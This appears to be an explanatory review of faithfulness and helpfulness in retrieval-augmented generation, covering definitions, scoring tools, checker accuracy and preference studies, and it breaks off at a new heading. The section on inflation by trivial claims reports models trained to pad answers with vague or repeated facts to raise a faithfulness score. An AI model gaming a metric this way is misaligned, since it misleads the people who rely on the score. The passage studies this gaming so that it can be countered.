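# Faithfulness and helpfulness in retrieval-augmented generation, and what is lost when value is reduced to what can be measured

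## What do faithfulness and helpfulness mean when a model answers from documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. A search component first searches a chosen collection of documents, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files or a product manual, for the passages that best match the question. The model then receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer. AI search engines and many customer-service assistants work this way.

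Faithfulness is how well the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer, and helpfulness is how well the answer serves the need of the person who asked. They often rise together, because a model that keeps to good documents invents less. But a model that never strays from its passages can still be unhelpful. Its answer may be thin, copied word for word, or wrong because the passages are wrong, or it may not answer at all.

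### How RAG works and why people use it

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They combined two stores of knowledge. One was model memory, meaning whatever a model retains from training in its numerical parameters. The other was a copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their system turns the question x and each chunk z into lists of numbers, called vectors, and ranks the chunks by the inner product of the two vectors, which is larger the better a chunk matches the question. A generator then estimates the probability of an answer y given the question and a chunk, and the system adds up these estimates over the best-ranked chunks:

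p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The weight p(z | x) grows with the inner product, so a chunk that matches the question well has more influence on the answer than one that barely matches.

Developers now mostly do something simpler. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, point out that the term has come to cover any pairing of a language model with document search, and that most people no longer train the model on the documents. Their own tutoring system for middle-school mathematics follows the three steps that Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, name retrieval, augmentation and generation:

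1. Retrieve: software compares the student's question with every subsection of a prealgebra textbook and takes the closest one.
2. Insert: the software puts that subsection into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, together with the question and an instruction.
3. Generate: the model, in this case GPT-3.5, writes the reply.

Designers can partly control faithfulness through the instruction they give the model. In one version, the model was to use the textbook section only if it was relevant, and in a stricter version it had to reference the section's content. Levonian and colleagues suspected a trade-off between faithfulness and helpfulness from the start, because no section fits every question and a model that has to use a poorly matched one may answer less well.

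One reason to give a model documents is that its memory goes out of date. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents whose contents change over time. The models answered 34% of the items correctly from memory and another 37% only when given the right document. They got the remaining 29% wrong even with the document in the prompt, so better search would not have helped with those items.

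Private documents are another reason to use retrieval. In *Orbit AI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial company workspace and tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on 80 questions about it. Without retrieval the model scored 23%, and 20 of those points came from correctly declining questions that had no answer in the workspace. Document retrieval raised the score to 60%, and tools that could also search task records and chat messages raised it to 86%.

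RAG also lets people check an answer. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that anyone can inspect and replace the documents, which is hard to do with a model's parameters. It is less certain that readers do check. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on an assistant for civil rights archives, refers to earlier work which found that even random citations significantly raised people's trust.

### Faithful, accurate, complete

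Faithfulness is a relation between an answer and a set of passages, so it is undefined when there are no passages. This is why *MuninAI* (2026), an evaluation of AI research assistants, reports no faithfulness score for the version without retrieval. Accuracy is whether a statement is true, regardless of what the passages contain.

An answer can be faithful to its sources and still be false. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026) note in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to web pages the system had retrieved, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Gupta and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a model correctly reports that its passages lack the evidence and so fails to answer a question that does have an answer.

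An answer can also be true and unfaithful. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks where the band One Direction is from. GPT-3.5 answered London, which matched the reference answer, and added the town of Mullingar, which was correct but had no support in the passages.

Researchers in automatic summarisation had met the same problem earlier. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a summary that placed a London mayoral election in 2016. The year was correct, but the news article never mentioned it. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. The best argument against allowing additions is that, in their data, the models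 of that time were wrong in over 90% of cases when they added something from outside the article. A rule against adding facts from memory is therefore more useful the more often the model's memory is wrong.

Helpfulness has no single measure. Researchers collect preference votes, in which people pick the better of two answers, and check answers for accuracy and completeness. Completeness is the share of the relevant points that an answer includes, and a faithfulness score leaves it out. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had models explain Formula 1 race strategy from timing data, where every relevant fact can be listed. On the Portuguese-language questions, 89% of grok-4.3's claims were supported by the data, the highest share of the six general-purpose models. But it stated only 46% of the relevant facts, and it came last of the six when the ranking combined both figures.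 In English the same model covered 84% of the facts and came first, so the gap between faithfulness and completeness varies with the language even for one model.

Authors disagree on what "faithful" means. Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, call a response grounded when the document contains it or a paraphrase of it. They call it faithful only if it also answers the question and follows from the conversation. In their example, a system asked for the capital of Spain answers "Castellano", a name for the Spanish language. That response is grounded if the word occurs in the document, but it isn't faithful. The choice of definition changed their results somewhat, as annotators judged 46% of the responses from GPT-3 with retrieval to be grounded and 40% to be faithful.

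Other papers define these terms differently. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses "groundedness" for the plain support of claims by evidence, while *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* treats declining to answer from irrelevant passages as part of faithfulness. In research on how models reason, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), faithfulness refers to whether a model's explanation reflects the process that led to its answer. The plain sense of faithfulness requires only that a statement be grounded, meaning that the passages support it. Its advantage is that it separates whether an answer is supported from whether it is useful.

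### One question, four answers

Suppose a dishwasher owner asks the manufacturer's assistant, "Why do my glasses come out cloudy, and can I get them clear again?" The search component finds two passages in the manual.

- Passage A: "White film on glassware is limescale, which forms when the softener level is too low for the local water."
- Passage B: "To change the softener level, hold the Program button for five seconds. Levels run from H1 (soft water) to H6 (very hard water)."

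The passages give a cause and a way to prevent more film. They contain nothing on how to rescue glasses that are already cloudy. Four answers are possible, among others:

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Copied sentence | "White film on glassware is limescale, which forms when the softener level is too low for the local water." |
| Refusal | "The manual does not explain how to make cloudy glasses clear again, so I cannot answer this question." |
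| Synthesis | "Your dishwasher is softening the water too little for your area, so limescale is settling on the glasses. Hold the Program button for five seconds and choose a higher level, up to H6, to stop it building up." |
| Synthesis completed from model memory | The synthesis, followed by: "To clear the glasses you have, soak them in white vinegar. If they stay cloudy, the glass itself has corroded, and that is permanent." |

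The copied sentence is the easiest to check because the owner can search the manual for the same words. It explains the cause, but the owner still has to work out what to do about it.

The refusal contains no false statement about dishwashers, and it is right that the manual has a gap. But it leaves out the half of the answer that the manual does contain, and an owner who reads the refusal may conclude that the manual is no use.

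In the synthesis, the model turns two passages into advice. This takes longer to check, because the owner has to read both passages and see that together they justify the instruction. The model also makes a small leap by treating the owner's word "cloudy" and the manual's "white film" as the same thing.

Only the completed answer addresses the whole question. Its last two sentences are true, but the passages don't support them, so a strict checker (a model that judges whether given text supports a given statement) would mark them as unfaithful. Bad advice from the model's memory would have looked just as confident. In this case, though, the addition from memory also protects the owner if the inference in the synthesis is wrong. Corroded glass looks cloudy too, and very soft water encourages corrosion, so an owner with corroded glasses who follows the purely faithful advice may make the corrosion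 worse.

### Wording, coverage and authority

The tension between faithfulness and helpfulness takes three forms, and a system can handle one of them well and another badly.

The first is whether to copy the sources' wording or explain what they say. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes five steps from one to the other. The first step, at the extractive end, is a list of excerpts from the sources. The second is an answer built from direct quotations, and the third is a paraphrase with the same information as the quotes behind it. The fourth is an entailed answer, which may drop details and combine facts, but anyone who accepts the quotes must accept the answer. The fifth, at the abstractive end, is an answer that may contain claims no quote supports. The synthesis about the dishwasher is meant to be entailed, and the completed answer is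 abstractive.

To compare the steps fairly, Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 write a quoted answer and then rewrite that answer in the other styles. Across their tests, which also included Google Gemini, people rated the more abstractive answers up to 200% more useful. The share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to verify the citations. These are the largest differences they found, not typical ones, but they are in the direction the dishwasher example suggests.

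Coverage is about where an answer should stop when the passages don't contain enough information to continue. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in them. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient. By this test, the two dishwasher passages are sufficient to answer what causes the film, but not how to fix it.

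Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined. But the same models were right 35–62% of the time when the retrieved passages were insufficient, so making them decline in those cases would have removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Lewis and colleagues had presented the ability to answer beyond the retrieved passages as a strength of RAG. On one set of questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a system that could only copy would have scored zero. Those correct answers would fail a strict test of faithfulness.

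When the passages and the model's memory disagree, the answer depends on which takes precedence. Suppose the manual has a misprint, and H1 is really the level for very hard water. An answer that follows the manual will mislead the owner. But a model that "corrects" manuals will also overrule a correct one whenever a manufacturer has numbered its levels in an unusual order. By default, models tend to follow the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models shown only a contradicting document followed it at least 95% of the time in nearly every condition, regardless of how well they had learned the fact.

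Pham Van and Tran show why no fixed policy settles the matter. Give a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and let π be the share of cases in which the passages are right. Any rule that ignores π then has the expected score

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when the passages are always right and S(0) its score when they are always wrong. This is a straight line, and a system that knows π can do at least as well at every point by switching rules as π changes. In their experiments, which kept each question fixed and altered only the facts supplied with it, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 points out of 100 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that consulted model memory first avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts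 were right. The sensible policy therefore depends on the collection. A model has little to set against a company's private files, and rather more to set against a forum joke about pizza.

Developers often settle these choices by looking at a score. A faithfulness score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the value they care about. Optimisation pressure is how hard they select or train a system to raise that score. Santillana points out that a model can get a perfect score by stating a single safe fact. A developer who chose among the four dishwasher answers by that score alone would have no reason to prefer the synthesis to the copied sentence, and would have a reason to cut the advice about vinegar.

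## How is faithfulness scored, and what do the scores miss?

The usual faithfulness score is the fraction of an answer's claims that a checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. Evaluation software splits the answer into claims, and the checker tests each one against the passages. Nobody has to write a reference answer first, so it is practical for developers to score every version of a system. But the result depends heavily on how the software splits the answer and on what the checker accepts as support.

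### From an answer to a number

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described a version of this procedure and released it as software, usually written RAGAS. A language model does all the judging:

1. Split: the model reads the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements.
2. Check: the model reads the passages and the statements, comments briefly on each statement, and gives a verdict of yes or no on whether the passages support it.
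3. Divide: the software computes F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that received a yes.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "How do I return a lamp?" The retrieved passages contain six points the customer needs: the 30-day limit, the original packaging, the return label on the account page, drop-off at any post office, the refund to the original card, and the wait of up to ten days for the money. Here are three possible replies.

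- Answer A: "You have 30 days to return the lamp in its original packaging. Print a label from your account page and take the parcel to any post office. Postage is free, and the refund goes to the card you paid with."
- Answer B, copied from the policy: "Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery."
- Refusal: "I cannot answer this question."

Answer A makes six claims. The passages support five of them but contain nothing about the sixth, the cost of postage. The answer also leaves out the ten-day wait, so it covers five of the six points.

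| Reply | Supported claims | Faithfulness | Points covered | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Answer B | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0 of 0 | undefined | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

The refusal makes no claims about returns, so the formula divides zero by zero and the evaluator has to choose how to score it. That choice can affect the average more than the system's behavior does. A system that gives answers like A to 50 questions and declines another 50 has an average faithfulness of 0.92 if refusals count as 1, 0.42 if they count as 0, and 0.83 if the evaluator leaves them out.

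Other evaluators skip the splitting and test whole sentences. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, use a checker g that returns the probability that the passages P support a sentence y_s. The sentence counts as supported if this probability reaches a threshold κ, and the score of an answer y with n sentences is

R(y) = (1/n) Σ 1[g(y_s, P) ≥ κ]

where 1[·] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. Answer A has three sentences, and the last one contains the unsupported claim about postage, so its score drops from 0.83 to 0.67. The text and the passages are the same in both cases. Scores from two tools are therefore hard to compare unless both tools count the same units.

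Splitting a sentence into separate facts does not clearly make the verdicts more reliable. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small checkers, compared checking a sentence whole with checking each of its facts and accepting the sentence only if every fact passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered the best small checker's by 1.4 points, and multiplied the cost by two to four. It does allow partial credit and help locate the faulty part of a sentence.

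### Citation recall and citation precision

Many systems attach citations to their sentences, which allows a stricter test that checks whether the specific passages a sentence cites support it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures for this in its ALCE benchmark.

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. For a statement s with a set of cited passages C, the software joins the passages into one text, and a checker φ returns 1 if that text supports the statement and 0 otherwise. The statement counts as supported if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1.

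Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- the passage alone does not support the statement, φ(c, s) = 0;
- the remaining citations still support it without c, φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations that each support the statement, because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

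Suppose passage 1 covers the time limit and packaging, passage 2 covers the label and drop-off, and passage 3 covers refunds. Answer A cites passage 1 after its first sentence, passages 2 and 3 after its second, and passage 3 after its third. Citation recall is 2/3, because no passage supports the third sentence's claim of free postage. Of the four citations, the first two score 1. Passage 3 scores 0 on the second sentence because it is irrelevant to it. It also scores 0 on the third sentence, even though it supports half of it, because the sentence isn't fully supported. Citation precision is therefore 2/4.

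ALCE's treatment of partial support is a known weakness. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring each claim within a sentence separately, describes a case in which one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE gives the second citation no credit. *ALiiCE* also notes that several cited passages joined together can exceed the checker's input limit, so supporting evidence may be cut off.

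### How a checker decides

The checker in ALCE is an entailment model, trained on pairs of texts to judge whether the first, the premise, establishes the second, the hypothesis. Entailment data usually has separate labels for contradiction and "neutral", which means that the premise neither establishes nor contradicts the hypothesis. To judge faithfulness, *MiniCheck* merges these two labels into a single category of unsupported claims.

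Sentences are hard to check when they contain several facts, or when the support for a fact lies in more than one place. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a broadcast in which one speaker reports that airlines say weather and labour problems are out of their control. Another replies that weather is understandable but that the airlines can control labour. A summary states that airlines consider both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". The second speaker disagrees only about labour, so the summary is wrong about weather, and a checker can only notice this by combining remarks from both speakers.

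To train a small model on such cases, the researchers had larger models write them. GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when taken together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other documents that each left one out. The documents with a missing sentence usually no longer supported the claim. In a second method, the researchers removed sentences from real documents. They combined the resulting 14,000 examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

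The best model in the MiniCheck paper has 770 million parameters. It scored 74.7 on the paper's benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines sets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. GPT-4 scored 75.3. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. At the lower price, a checker can score the very large number of answers that a training run produces.

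*MiniCheck* tests a claim against each document separately and accepts it if any single document supports it. An inference that two passages justify only when combined, like the advice about the dishwasher's softener level, can therefore fail. The researchers note that an evaluator can avoid this by joining the documents first, though none of their datasets required it.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the checker if an evaluator gives it suitable instructions, as in RAGAS, but the results depend heavily on those instructions. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 50 questions about recent events, with and without the relevant Wikipedia text, and annotators picked the more faithful answer in each pair. The answer with the higher RAGAS score matched the annotators' choice 95% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% when the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate faithfulness from 0 to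 10, and to 54%, close to chance, when they asked it to choose between the two answers. The 95% is impressive for such a simple procedure, but the test was easy because only one answer in each pair was written from the text. Most developers need to compare two systems that both have the passages.

### How far checkers agree with people

LLM-AggreFact is a harder test. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that accepted everything would score 50. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published system scored 79.45 in November 2026, on a version of the benchmark with 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Their own system, which combines three models, scored 79.51, which is effectively a tie.

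The average hides large differences between kinds of material. On RAGTruth, a dataset of RAG answers, the leading systems score between 87 and 91. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, they all score around 60. GPT-4 scored 59.2 there in the 2024 tests, so two years of better models have brought almost no improvement. Teams in medicine or law should be wary of a checker's overall score.

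Hobbs and Hinson also give the two rates separately for a pair of commercial checkers. Each accepts about 89% of supported claims and catches about 67% of unsupported ones. If those rates stay constant, a system whose true faithfulness is f will receive an average score of

0.89 · f + 0.33 · (1 − f) = 0.33 + 0.56 · f

because the checker wrongly accepts the remaining 33% of unsupported claims. Two systems with true scores of 0.90 and 0.80 would then get 0.83 and 0.78. Their order is right, but the gap between them has shrunk by almost half. The flags on individual claims are less useful still. Among 100 claims of which 90 are supported, the checker would flag about 17, and 10 of those would be false alarms.

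Studies that compare checkers with their own annotators often report higher agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three recent models agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims and with another, who labelled a different sample, on 90.1% to 95.0%. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, which is about as often as the models agreed with them.

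*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares GPT-4o with human judges on how well passages support the claims made by 45 systems across 36 topics. GPT-4o gave the same label as the human judge 56% of the time when the judge worked from scratch, and 72% of the time when the judge started from the model's labels and corrected them. Most mismatches involved claims that the passages supported only in part. When another person and a different model re-examined the disputed cases, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge, and the researchers found that some judges had not read the passages carefully. The rise to 72% is harder to interpret, because judges who see a model's label first may be inclined to accept it.

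Agreement statistics can mislead too. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Gao and colleagues measured the ALCE checker's agreement with people and found a kappa of 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. But kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every claim is supported, as is common in RAG. *ragR* (2026) describes two annotators who disagreed on just 1 of 30 statements. One of them had marked all 30 as supported, so expected and observed agreement were both 29/30, and kappa was zero.

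Some errors come from the software around the checker. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares ordinary RAG with a system that answers from a wiki that a language model compiled in advance. The first version of the scorer read only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. This truncated the evidence for 49 of the 50 sampled RAG claims and for none of the wiki claims. The scorer agreed with the human annotators on only 17 of the RAG claims. Both annotators considered 78% of the RAG claims supported. Without the human check, the bug in the scorer would have looked like a defect in the RAG system.

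Choosing answers by their score adds a further error. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. Part of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the checker scored too high. Different checkers score different answers too high, so a developer can detect this error by scoring the chosen answers with a checker that wasn't used to choose them. The best checker also depends on the task. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), none of eight models was best both at judging whether a source was relevant and at judging whether it supported the claim.

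### Supported, or merely not contradicted?

Free postage in answer A is an example of a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict. Under the RAGAS definition it counts against the answer. Other tools count only contradictions. If an answer has s supported claims, c contradicted claims and u claims that the passages leave open, the two scores are

support score = s / (s + c + u)

non-contradiction score = (s + u) / (s + c + u)

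Answer A has a support score of 0.83 and a non-contradiction score of 1.00. The difference between the two scores is always the share of open claims, which the passages neither support nor contradict. Those are mostly claims the model adds from memory. When there are no passages, every claim is open, so the support score is 0 and the non-contradiction score is 1, whatever the answer contains.

Two recent studies ran into these extremes. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five retrieval methods and a version with no passages on 250 biomedical questions. It used DeepEval, an evaluation package that measures faithfulness by checking for contradictions. The version without passages scored 0.978 on faithfulness, higher than the five with retrieval, which scored between 0.893 and 0.902. But it scored only 0.287 on the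 relevance of its answers to the question, while the others scored between 0.658 and 0.701.

Bal and Puhan recognise that the 0.978 is an artefact and warn against reading faithfulness without other measures, but their paper still mixes up the definitions. Its methods section defines faithfulness as the passages supporting every claim. This is the RAGAS definition, and it would have given a score near zero. The paper also averages four measures into a composite score, and the artefact accounts for more than three quarters of that score for the version without passages. The prompt may also have contributed to the 0.978, since it told the model to reply that the evidence was insufficient if the documents fell short. Such a reply contradicts nothing and has little relevance to the question.

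*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) reports the opposite result. They built an assistant that helps software engineers document their design decisions, and tested retrieval on 84 questions about engineering standards. They measured faithfulness as the share of supported claims, using RAGAS with a small OpenAI model as the judge. Answers without retrieval scored 0.007, and answers with retrieval scored 0.974 or 0.979, depending on the method.

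Krijgsman and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that retrieval has a real effect. The inference is weak because, with no passages to support a claim, the score had to be close to zero even if every answer was correct. The high scores with retrieval show that the model kept to its passages. Comparing them with the 0.007 scored without retrieval doesn't show whether retrieval made the answers better, and the answers without retrieval scored slightly higher on relevance, at 0.780 against 0.754 and 0.731 with it. *MuninAI* avoids both problems by reporting no faithfulness score for a system without retrieval.

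Both definitions are valid, but they suit different systems. The non-contradiction score suits a system that may add information not in its documents but must not contradict them, and the support score suits a system whose every claim should be traceable by a reader. Santillana labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and reports the shares of supported and contradicted claims. This is more informative than either score alone, because invented additions and misreadings of the source need different fixes.

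### What the ratio leaves out

Even with a perfect checker, the claim ratio would measure only part of what makes an answer good. It measures precision but not recall, which corresponds to completeness. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) scores the two separately, using precision for faithfulness and recall against a reference answer for correctness.

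Omission is the most obvious problem that faithfulness scores miss. Answer B beats answer A on faithfulness because it leaves out nearly everything. A common remedy is to combine precision P and recall R in their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Answer A then gets 0.83 and answer B gets 0.29. But recall requires a list of the points a good answer should contain, which developers rarely have for open-ended questions. Asking for complete answers is not enough either. When Santillana told five models to state every fact that the racing data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved.

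The faithfulness score also doesn't measure relevance. It compares the answer only with the passages, so an accurate account of the shop's gift-card policy would score 1.00 as a reply to the question about the lamp if the policy was among the passages. RAGAS therefore measures relevance separately. A model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the software computes their average similarity to the user's question. This measure was less accurate in the tests by Es and colleagues, matching human judgments 78% of the time, compared with 95% for faithfulness.

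The formula doesn't measure clarity either. Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts on their own benchmark: answering with the whole top-ranked passage, cited to itself, and answering with only its first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores. The whole passage scored badly on a separate measure of fluency because it was much longer than a normal answer, and the two sentences scored badly on correctness because they covered too little. Citation scores alone would have ranked both above any answer a model wrote itself. Copying single sentences also tends to score well because, as Pham and colleagues put it, the passages support a copied sentence almost by construction.

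The formula also ignores the quality of the source, so the advice to add glue to pizza sauce would count as fully supported.

### Inflation by trivial claims

Adding obviously true claims can also raise an answer's score, because every claim counts equally. If 3 of an answer's 6 claims are supported, it scores 0.50. Adding six trivially true claims raises that to 9 out of 12, or 0.75, without telling the reader anything new.

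Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested whether a model could learn to inflate its score on FActScore, which splits a generated biography into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. FActScore measures accuracy against an encyclopedia instead of faithfulness to retrieved passages, but the arithmetic is the same. They note that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. When they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write vague but safe biographies, its score rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version trained to repeat easy facts reached 78.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with vague biographies.

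Filler can offset errors in the score. Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added vague or repetitive sentences. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

The proposed remedy, Core, filters the claims before the checker scores them. It gives each claim c a weight of −log P(c | H), where H is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from the list has a probability near one and therefore a weight near zero. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, so a repeated fact counts once. After filtering, the score for vague biographies from Mistral-7B fell from 83.0% to 36.2% and the score for those from GPT-2 fell to 0.68%, while the score for normal biographies fell only from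 54.0% to 49.6%.

Pham and colleagues use a simpler filter for RAG. They run the same checker with the question in place of the passages, and call any sentence that passes vacuous. "The song was released" is vacuous in an answer to a question about a song, because the question already implies it.

Trivial claims seem to have little effect on the FActScore of answers that nobody has tuned to the measure. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to claims from several splitting methods, and the score changed by no more than two percent for all but one of them. It fell by almost four percent for the exception, a method that adds context to each sentence before splitting it. The jump from 54.0% to 83.0% came from models that Jiang and colleagues had trained to write the kind of text that scores highly.

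## Do people prefer answers that stay closer to the sources?

People usually prefer answers that take their content from sources but reword it and fit it to the question. There is much less evidence that they prefer an answer because its sources support it. In a typical preference study, raters compare or rate answers to the same question but seldom open the sources, so they can easily reward an answer that only looks well supported.

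### A tutor with a textbook

Levonian and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 with their mathematics tutor, which used GPT-3.5, now an old model. From 554 posts on a students' discussion board, they picked 51 questions about facts or concepts, such as how to multiply fractions. The tutor answered each question under three conditions: without the textbook (no guidance), with an instruction to use a textbook section only if it was relevant (low guidance), and with an instruction that required it to use the section (high guidance).

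Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the replies, three or four to each set. They preferred low guidance to both high guidance and no guidance. High guidance did no better than no guidance, although they judged its replies the most grounded in the textbook.

This result is weaker evidence that people dislike too much faithfulness than it first appears. The raters did not find the low-guidance replies significantly more grounded than the replies without the textbook, so groundedness is unlikely to be why low guidance won. Among the low-guidance replies, a reply's rank had almost no correlation with its groundedness (r = −0.08).

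Another possible explanation is that low guidance let the model ignore unhelpful sections. This was plausible because only a third of the retrieved sections contained even a partial answer. But when Levonian and colleagues rated each section's relevance, they found no significant relationship between relevance and preference. The reason for the raters' choice is still unclear.

Raters also agreed only weakly about groundedness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was only 0.35. No students took part, because the researchers had ethical concerns about showing them an untested system. The researchers also told raters to consider whether a reply answered the question and was factually correct. Teachers can judge that for a question about fractions, so their rankings reflect both accuracy and presentation. A 13-year-old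 who doesn't know the answer might rank the same replies differently.

In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) raised faithfulness in another way and found no sign that readers minded. They assume that a good explanation answers more than the literal question. Someone who asks what "dependency injection" means in programming probably also needs to know what a dependency is. Ordinary RAG retrieves passages only for the literal question, so the model fills in the background from memory. Their system also retrieves textbook passages for up to five of these unspoken questions.

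They tested it on 90 popular programming questions. For GPT-3.5, the median share of an explanation's clauses that closely matched the textbook rose from 40% to 52%. In a separate test, 165 people rated explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for satisfaction, relevance and correctness, and none of these ratings fell significantly.

That is weaker than showing the ratings stayed the same. For GPT-4o, the gain in faithfulness was not significant either, so its ratings were a weak test. The interface also removed the textbook references, so raters judged the explanations without seeing how well the book supported them. Still, the result is a useful counterpoint to the mathematics tutor. Making a model use a poorly matched passage may harm an answer in a way that giving it more of the right passages does not.

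### The correlation of −0.96

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, reported a much stronger conflict between well-supported citations and usefulness. In early 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Human annotators checked the citations and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each response was helpful and informative, which the researchers call perceived utility.

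On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The annotators still gave the responses an average utility rating of 4.50. These figures describe products from the first months of AI search, not current ones.

The averages for each product were as follows.

| Product | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility |
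|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

The correlation between citation precision and perceived utility is −0.96, but it is based on only four data points, one for each product. Under the usual statistical assumptions, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to about zero. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.78. Across all four products, the correlation between citation recall and perceived utility is only −0.53, and perplexity.ai scored higher than Bing Chat on both.

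The products' utility scores also differ by no more than 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The products differed in much more than their citations. NeevaAI, for example, declined almost 23% of the queries. The correlation therefore can't show that improving a product's citations would make its answers less useful.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the correlation arose because some products copied from the pages they cited. Copied text almost always matches its citation, but it may not answer the question. To test for copying, they had annotators paste in the sentences that supported each statement, and then measured the overlap in wording. On a scale from 0 to 100, Bing Chat scored 44 and the other products scored between 22 and 30.

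One query was whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society. Bing Chat replied with statements about biological evolution, closely paraphrased from two webpages. The citations were correct, but the answer was irrelevant. A system could avoid this failure without becoming less faithful to its sources, for example by looking for better pages or by pointing out that the ones it found were about biology.

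### Rewording helps before invention does

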